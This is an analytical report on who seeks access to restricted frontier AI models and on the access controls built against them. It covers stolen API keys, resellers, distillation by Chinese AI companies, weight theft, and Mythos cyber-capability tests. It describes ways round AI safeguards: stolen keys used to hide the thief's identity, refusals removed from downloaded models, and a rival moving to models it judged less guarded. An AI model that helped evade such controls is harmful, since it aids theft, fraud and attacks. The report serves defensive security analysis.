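# Who Wants Access to Frontier AI Models, and Which Intruders Access Controls Should Be Built to Stop

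## Restricted AI models and the kinds of access an outsider can gain

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable when it is made. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to most of their frontier models to anyone who opens an account. A restricted model is one that its developer offers only to chosen users or keeps for internal use, usually because the skills that make it valuable would also help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon.

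Restricting a model requires access controls, which are measures that limit who may use or copy it, and how much. Examples include passwords, passport checks on new customers, filters that block certain requests, and locked doors around the computers that store the model. These measures guard against what security specialists call threat actors, which can be individuals, groups or governments, from a bored student to a foreign intelligence service. Threat actors may try to get in without permission, or may use the access they already have to do harm.

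How much an actor's access matters depends on uplift, which is how much more the actor can do with a model than without it. A model that writes working attack code gives a lot of uplift to someone who could never write it, but less to a team that writes such code for a living.

### From public release to internal use

Developers release models at roughly four levels. Anthropic has used all of them for closely related models within a single year.

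| Level | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone with an account, under the general rules of use | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 |
| Public with safeguards | Anyone, but filters block risky requests or pass them to a weaker model | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Trusted access | Users the developer has vetted, who get abilities withheld from the public | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
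| Internal only | The developer's own staff | An early version of Mythos Preview, from 24 February 2026 |

The February date comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the technical report that Anthropic published with the model. Some developers go beyond these levels and publish a model for anyone to download, after which they can no longer control who has access to it.

The second and third levels are closer than their names suggest. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products in June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 redirects certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager admitted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are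 now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company had set these filters conservatively and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. Trusted access is partly a remedy for this. OpenAI runs a similar two-tier system.

Trusted access has since split into grades. Under the version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) in effect since October, individual researchers and ordinary security teams can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission, and it allows them to develop exploits. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payment systems, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Every grade forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction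 of data.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but chose not to put on general sale, brought most of this about. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who tested the model for Anthropic, attribute its skill at attack to general gains in coding, reasoning and independent work, and the same gains made it better at repairing software. A developer therefore cannot easily leave out the dangerous abilities and can only decide who gets access to the whole model.

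Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits are separate skills. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses such a flaw, for example to take over a machine.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Carlini and colleagues report that the search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings.

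The jump in the second skill was larger. Opus 4.6, the previous model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This is very direct uplift, but these were professional engineers at an AI company, so their success is less evidence of what a complete novice could do.

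Those results come from the model's developer, but the British government's AI Security Institute ran separate tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

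The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. It said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

Anthropic's case for withholding the model was mostly about timing. Carlini and colleagues expect such tools to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they warn that attackers could benefit first if developers release the tools carelessly. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability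 to turn a flaw into a finished attack.

So Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. The 12 launch partners were Anthropic itself, three big cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted just over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use across the project.

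Other organisations lobbied for access for two months, according to Axios, and on 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But the number of organisations understates how many people can reach a model. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people probably had access through the first few dozen companies alone.

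### The dispute over how dangerous Mythos is

Some people questioned Anthropic's account. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez he was unsure how much of the danger was real. A US official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* accused Anthropic of "fear tactics".

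Looking at motives doesn't help much here. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and the official served a government that was in court with Anthropic over military contracts. Anthropic gains when customers believe its model is uniquely powerful. The actions of the critics' own organisations are more informative. OpenAI was vetting security researchers before giving them its own less restricted models, and several government agencies were asking for Mythos while the official complained about it.

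In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks the sceptics had relied on scores from an earlier internal version of Mythos, or on tests too easy to show a gap between the two models.

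The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

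Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, widely used and heavily audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. Other AI scanners had already checked the code, though, so there may have been little left to find.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities are more than hype, and that a wide release would probably force software makers to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That seems right for exploit development. For finding flaws, an intruder gains less from Mythos than Anthropic's launch material suggests, because the gain should be measured against the models he could already use.

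The lead was also temporary. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. If the tasks stayed comparable, Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, has more raw ability to carry out such attacks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, and only the safeguards keep the public from using that ability.

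### Using a model, copying its abilities, holding its weights

News reports often say that someone "got access" to a restricted model. This can mean three different things, and the developer's chances of undoing the damage depend on which one happened.

**Use through an account or key.** The intruder uses somebody's account or API key to send requests to the model, which stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partner. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model, with the use billed to the key's owner. The intruder can do whatever the account or key allows. An ordinary customer's login gives him Fable with its filters, while an account with Red Team Access would let him develop exploits, so the most trusted customers are also the most attractive targets.

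The developer's safeguards keep working during this kind of intrusion. Filters still check requests, and Anthropic keeps Mythos usage data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. The company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a verified user's access at any time. Where its programme allows API keys, they must expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. A developer can also cut off all customers at once. Mythos 5 went offline for everyone for a while because of US export controls, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations once the government approved.

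A developer can revoke an intruder's access only after finding the intruder, and the group that used Mythos Preview without permission in April still had access about two weeks later, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Revocation also cannot recall what the model has already produced, so an exploit keeps working after the account closes, until someone fixes the flaw it uses.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The copier begins as an ordinary user, sending a great many requests and saving every answer, so all the account controls still apply at that stage. Some controls target distillation directly. When Fable 5 passes distillation requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, the copier gets poorer material to train on.

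The developer can close the copier's accounts and stop further collection, but it can't control a model that has already been trained. That model runs on the copier's machines without the original's filters or monitoring. It refuses dangerous requests only if the copier wants it to or if it learned to refuse from the original's answers. The copy has only some of the original's abilities and is strongest in the areas the copier asked about. Making one also requires a decent starting model, chips and skilled staff, so distillation suits a rival AI company far better than a hobbyist.

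**Holding the weights.** Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. This is the most complete kind of access. A thief would need enough specialised chips to run a frontier model, but would then have all of its abilities, including those that the filters hide from the public.

Splitting a model into public and restricted versions gives no protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so someone who stole the weights behind the public product would also have the restricted one. The thief would have no filters to get past, and the developer would have no record of what he did and no account to close. The stolen model would still tend to refuse harmful requests, as it was trained to, but the thief could weaken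 that tendency with further training.

A developer cannot take stolen weights back. The weights may lose their advantage as newer models overtake them, but at the pace of 2026 that may take months, and a thief could do a lot of harm in that time. RAND, an American research organisation, therefore designed its five security levels to protect weights from being stolen.

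## Listing the actors: curious individuals, activists and criminal groups

Most people who obtained a frontier model's weights would be unable to run them. Actors without a state or large company behind them usually just want to use a model that someone else runs and, if possible, someone else pays for.

The fullest public account of such people is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic gives each group it catches misusing its models a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which anyone can buy, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. The damage in these cases therefore shows what the actors could do without a restricted model.

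| Actor | What it mainly wants | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | To satisfy curiosity, status | Forum members who used Mythos Preview |
| Bargain hunter | Cheap use of a model | Customers of the reseller Poison Claude |
| Activist | Political damage, free computing, cover | GTG-50029 |
| Extortionist, alone or in a group | Ransom, data to sell, free computing | GTG-2002, GTG-50014, GTG-50020 |
| Broker | Profit from resale | GTG-50021 |

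### Hobbyists and bargain hunters

Hobbyists who follow news of unreleased models want to try them early, and they often want credit for doing so. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, starting the day Anthropic announced it, and showed a reporter screenshots and a live demonstration. Their openness with the press suggests they probably did not plan to keep the access for profit.

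Other curious outsiders look for flaws and report them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, some before release, describes a security researcher who found a way to read unpublished test data through its website. The researcher told METR, which fixed the flaw and paid a reward. But one criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected such rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted, so a polite report of a flaw is weak evidence that the sender is harmless.

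Many people want frontier models at a lower price. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, finds that programmers looking for cheap access make up much of the customer base of transfer stations, which are proxy services that resell models to people the developer does not serve. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that one cut-price reseller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. Kirk, who works for the login security company Okta, thinks some buyers do not realise that they are breaking the AI company's rules, because the resellers' websites look professional. These customers do not break into anything themselves, but their money gives other people a reason to do so.

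### A lone activist

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic counted as targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign management platform, including people's political opinions.

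Anthropic mentions no attempt to make money from this. The activist wanted to expose people, and built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, including national health identifiers. It ran on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who operates a site, and let visitors look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. Much of this was ordinary software work, including ranking rules and tests like those of a commercial product, and a filter that looks for attack code might have flagged little of it.

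The activist was acting for a cause but was still careless with bystanders. After breaking into a news outlet, the activist profiled thousands of visitors' browsers while looking for the editors' logins.

Anthropic thinks that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and lone hackers broke into large organisations long before language models existed. The breadth of the work is better evidence of uplift than any single break-in, because one person found the targets, wrote the tools, sorted the data and published it.

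The campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from legitimate users. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

### Extortion, alone and in groups

Criminals mostly want money, and a single person can now run an extortion campaign that looks like the work of a gang. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* summarises a case from August 2025, in which a cybercriminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*, the ransom demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, and Claude helped set them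 by analysing the victims' stolen financial records.

GTG-50014 is a looser set of people whom Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They each had their own tools and habits, but Anthropic infers from their similar methods and aims that they belonged to one operation.

They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic reports, without confirming it, their claim that they could control the current in the home electric car chargers of an energy company's customers. Another affiliate broke into a software provider to reach its customers, extracted data belonging to about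 200 of them, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

Some of these people were careless. A French-speaking operator using the name frkoo ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police, and left his server address and several passwords and tokens exposed. Careless people can also do damage on this scale, so developers can't plan only for meticulous professionals.

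The affiliates found AI keys while robbing companies for other reasons, then switched to using those keys for their own work. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, during which he broke into a French retail chain and kept attacking a nonprofit.

Criminals sometimes steal a model itself. SiliconANGLE reports that one group stole a healthcare company's in-house model along with its drug research, and demanded money to keep them private. The model was far from a frontier model, but the case suggests that people without enough chips to run a model may still steal its weights, because they can demand money for not releasing them.

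### What a stolen key is worth

According to Anthropic, a stolen API key is attractive because thieves can sell it, use it to run their own work at the owner's expense, and make that work look like the owner's.

Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a website, silver.inc, that resold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price and took payment by PayPal. Kirk, writing in September 2026, found some sellers offering 70% to 90% off. The average price of an AI account on criminal markets doubled in 2026, according to Google research reported by Techzine. These figures are consistent because resellers use whole accounts to supply the discounted access.

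Low prices are not always a sign of theft. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a reseller that listed GLM, a Chinese model, at about a twentieth of the official price. But anyone can download GLM and run it, so the reseller could have been selling access to its own copy.

**Computing.** Most AI services bill by use, and the owner of a stolen key may learn of the theft only from the bill. Hijacking access to a large language model is known as LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that the company's incident responders handled. In some of these cases, charges passed $100,000 in a day, and some companies' totals reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves, according to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

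Citing the same research, Sugue (2026) adds in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that one victim's account received over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or about 17 a second. Several victims had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used, so a company that doesn't use AI can still be billed for it.

Small firms may be least able to absorb such a bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a Mexican software company that normally spent about $180 a month on AI ran up $82,314 in charges in roughly two days in February. By early March, Google had not reduced the bill.

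Expert users can miss the theft too. In March 2026 someone stole a key from METR and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's own tests use so much computing that the heavy use looked normal. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, with no way to set a spending limit on the key. A seven-day expiry like the one Anthropic sets for verified security users might have ended the theft sooner, unless the thief could also steal the new key.

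Adding these losses together could count some of them twice. Google, Unit 42 and Okta each describe a bill of close to $1 million without naming the victim, so they may be describing the same bill. Okta also lists a $600,000 loss at an AI testing organisation, which is almost certainly METR.

A stolen key hides the thief, because every request made with it carries the owner's name. Kirk points out that this makes it much harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source. A stolen key also gets around identity checks, because the developer has already verified the real owner. When the developer blocks the key, it cuts off a real customer, and the thief moves on to another key.

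Pogorelec reports that the security company Bitsight studied 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller marketing an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer supplies the keys and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. Using other people's identities doesn't always prevent detection, though, and Anthropic found GTG-50029 despite its use of them.

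Nobody has a reliable count of stolen keys, but Okta examined one sample. On 2 August 2026, criminals used the messaging service Telegram to give away data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, as sellers often do to attract subscribers. Okta found AI-related login tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password, on most of the machines. That share is high largely because it includes Google logins, which open a person's email as well as Google's AI services, so the figures for Anthropic are more informative. Okta found 561 Anthropic tokens on 404 machines, about 7% of the machines in the sample, and 164 of those tokens had not expired. The sample also contained 24 working API keys for OpenAI, Google's Gemini and two other services. That number is small, but it comes from one giveaway, and a thief can run up a very large bill with a single key.

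### Brokers, and a reseller that robbed its customers

Google has started to see some people steal keys and others sell the access. The sellers pool stolen keys behind gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers". Sugue reports that one such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while it shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single victim. A reseller who paid that bill would need to sell some 16,000 monthly subscriptions to break even.

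In cases Unit 42 handled, thieves put exposed keys to use in a resale service within minutes. Newcomers can also find buyers. Sophos, another security company, watched two unfamiliar sellers offer AI access on underground forums and soon attract interest and endorsements. Sophos attributes the demand to criminals often lacking the budgets and commercial tools that defenders have.

Brokers use promotional credits as well as stolen access. Kirk reports that Poison Claude ran on $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud service, and that another reseller claimed to use the credits AI companies give to start-ups, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. Bots register false accounts in bulk to collect such offers. At one AI video company with a free trial, Okta logged over 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses. Securing customers' keys wouldn't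 cut off this supply, which depends on how carefully a developer checks new accounts.

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, also cheated its customers. It advertised cheap access to Claude, but Anthropic found that the group secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The software that customers installed also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

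Stolen access to an ordinary model may be losing its appeal for the more skilled criminals. Bitsight saw forum discussion of freely downloadable models such as GLM and DeepSeek rise sharply, though forum talk is only a rough guide to what criminals do. A criminal can run these models on rented servers, where no developer checks requests or bans accounts, and some forum members remove the models' tendency to refuse. Someone who already has a model that won't refuse him has little reason to steal access to another, unless it can do things his can't.

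### The actor that went after an unreleased Claude

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor, wanted that kind of model. It broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums.

GTG-50020 then used the same skills against the AI industry. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which held the keys that the vendor's live products used to access several AI providers. It stole these keys before anything else and switched its own work to them, using them to continue attacking the vendor while also attacking unrelated targets.

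It then used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days, or roughly one every three hours. It repeated an attack that had already worked, with small adjustments.

GTG-50020's stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen avenues, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from customers' systems and that the actor never got into Anthropic's own. Anthropic does not explain why the actor wanted the model. Given the actor's history, resale or better tools for extortion seem the most likely reasons.

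Attacking the companies around a developer was a sensible plan. Anthropic says that several groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, since these organisations can hold keys that ordinary customers never get. METR, for example, sorts its keys by sensitivity. The key it lost in March opened only public models, but METR guards others more closely, including keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. Anyone who stole one of those would have what GTG-50020 was looking for without breaking into the developer's systems.

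Attackers targeted METR in a sustained campaign in early May. METR received a tip-off that they appeared to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. The attackers relied heavily on AI agents to probe METR's public systems and also tried to trick its staff. METR took nearly all its public services offline while it investigated, and found no sign that the attackers had read private data.

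However, the attackers came close to reaching sensitive model outputs. The flaw that the friendly researcher reported had accidentally exposed some of them, and the attackers had probed the same part of the site without finding the flaw. The incident resembles GTG-50020's campaign, but METR does not identify its attackers and Anthropic does not name the thirty companies, so no public information links the two.

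GTG-50020 also mass-produced verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and hijacked real people's identity checks while they were completing them. Trusted access schemes rely on vetting, so developers have as much reason to worry about this experience as about the group's failed attempts to gain access. Members of an online forum did get to use Mythos Preview, so the failure of a dozen routes doesn't mean every route was closed.

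### What outsiders can check

Most of this evidence comes from companies whose services or customers were attacked by criminals, and from security firms with products to sell. Okta and Palo Alto Networks, for example, recommend their own products in the articles that describe the danger.

Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's September report was "more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated it uncritically. One social media post carries little authority, but the complaint is fair about much of the report. Anthropic describes most victims only as "an airline" or "an energy company", and outsiders cannot read the Claude conversations its account depends on. They have to take its word that GTG-50020 was after a pre-release model and that every attempt failed. The second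 claim calls for more caution because it makes Anthropic look good.

Outsiders can check some parts of Anthropic's report. Anthropic published internet addresses and domains that several of the groups used, so other companies can search their own records for them. In one of the report's espionage cases, Microsoft had described the same method of attack two months earlier.

Other evidence does not depend on Anthropic. METR described its own embarrassing losses and has no security product to sell. Okta's figures come from files that criminals handed out on Telegram, so another analyst with the same files could repeat the count. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026), an independent researcher who runs decoy computers, planted false cloud credentials on them and watched a thief take 53 in six days. The thief tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of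 stealing it.

Together, these sources leave little doubt that criminals steal AI access in bulk. There is much less evidence that some criminals are targeting unreleased models, and it consists mainly of Anthropic's account and the tip-off to METR.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It could also describe only the people it caught. A criminal who used one stolen key sparingly and kept his own servers hidden might not appear in any report, so carelessness like frkoo's may be more common among criminals who get caught than among all who try.

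## Listing the actors: rival AI companies

A rival AI company wants access to a stronger company's model mainly to train its own model on the outputs, and it can use a public model for that. Anthropic says that every distillation campaign it found between February and August 2026 targeted generally available models, and that it saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

### What a rival gains

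Good training data is expensive, especially worked solutions to hard problems. A former engineer at the Chinese technology group Alibaba, quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), said developers who are short of computing power are drawn to American models because they can pay once for a model's answer to a difficult question, keep it if it is useful, and train their own model on it.

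Distillation can use a small number of answers. In a 2024 project described in the same article, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

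Distillation also saves time. A company that copies another model's answers doesn't have to discover for itself how to make a model reason well, and it can start copying each new model as soon as it is released. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

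Rivals also use the stronger model as a research assistant. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and help design new models. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, had Claude grade its models' answers and filter its training data, and the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Much of this looks like ordinary software work, so a developer that watches only for bulk copying would probably miss it.

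### Permitted and covert distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and some publish models whose licences let anyone distil them. AsiaOne notes that the practice is not illegal.

Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company extracts a model's abilities covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts. Legitimate distillation uses the same training method, but the model's owner has agreed to it and the company doing it doesn't hide its identity.

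Some cases fall in between. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, but the Shanghai researchers disclosed in a published paper which OpenAI models they had used. The rules on Claude are clearer because Anthropic does not sell it in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A company such as Alibaba therefore breaks Anthropic's rules by using Claude at all, whatever it does with the answers.

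### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns, according to the law and security publication Lawfare. Google described a campaign that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than three quarters of the exchanges to MiniMax.

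In April the White House made a similar accusation against "foreign entities, principally based in China". *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June.

Anthropic's September report raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million and gave figures for four other companies.

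| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
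| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | | |

The totals cover periods of very different lengths, and DeepSeek looks much closer to Alibaba in exchanges per day. The increases since February are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have become better at recognising campaigns as well as facing bigger ones. Anthropic does not explain why Alibaba's total jumped from 29 million to 151 million exchanges, but the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day, so the weeks after the June letter could account for much of the increase.

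An exchange also doesn't always produce a new training example. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its roughly three million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some of the other companies' exchanges were requests from their own customers.

At the peak of its activity, Alibaba spread its requests over more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 requests per account per day. A programmer who leaves an AI agent running could send that many, so an individual account may not have looked strange. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually.

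The US government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory published on 8 September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, and covers campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

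Anthropic and the agencies agree on five companies. Only the agencies accuse StepFun, and only Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime.

### Transfer stations

Rival companies mostly reach Claude through transfer stations, the same kind of reseller that supplies programmers who want a discount. A station spreads its customers' requests across stolen API keys and accounts opened under false identities, and replaces any account that the developer bans. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

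Some stations also save their customers' conversations with Claude, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts to AI companies. SenseTime trained on such transcripts, which it bought from data vendors. A programmer who uses a station for cheap coding help may therefore unknowingly supply training data to a rival, which never has to contact Anthropic's systems itself.

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of owning a station through a shell company. The station sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations. Selling only those models is weak evidence for that, since people in China can buy Chinese models directly and don't need a reseller for them. Hidden ownership by an AI company is more suspicious, but Anthropic does not publish its evidence that MiniMax owns the station.

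Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through outside programming tools.

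Among the people whose requests reached Claude in this way were

- a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing camera footage to see whether one individual was behaving abnormally;
- a technician handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry;
- engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police.

None of them had tried to use Claude, as far as Anthropic can tell. So a developer investigating a suspicious account may find a rival's employee, the rival's paying customer and a state body behind it, but only the employee has chosen to get around the developer's rules.

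Some state-linked users choose to use Claude through intermediaries. One reseller's relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone who used Claude to write a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. Another platform served dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but its operator returned within days.

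State institutions have also distilled models. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers training Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Labels such as "competitor" and "state" are therefore a poor guide to what will happen to a model's answers after they leave the developer.

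Shared accounts also make the numbers less certain. Some accounts in the pools that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't check how it divided the traffic between companies that used the same resellers.

### Zhipu's change of target

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy American models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice problems and set out to collect a leading model's solutions.

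Zhipu's employees began with Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale. Fable's safeguards against hacking requests degraded the results, and the employees eventually gave up on it. They moved to the top model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says the employees chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

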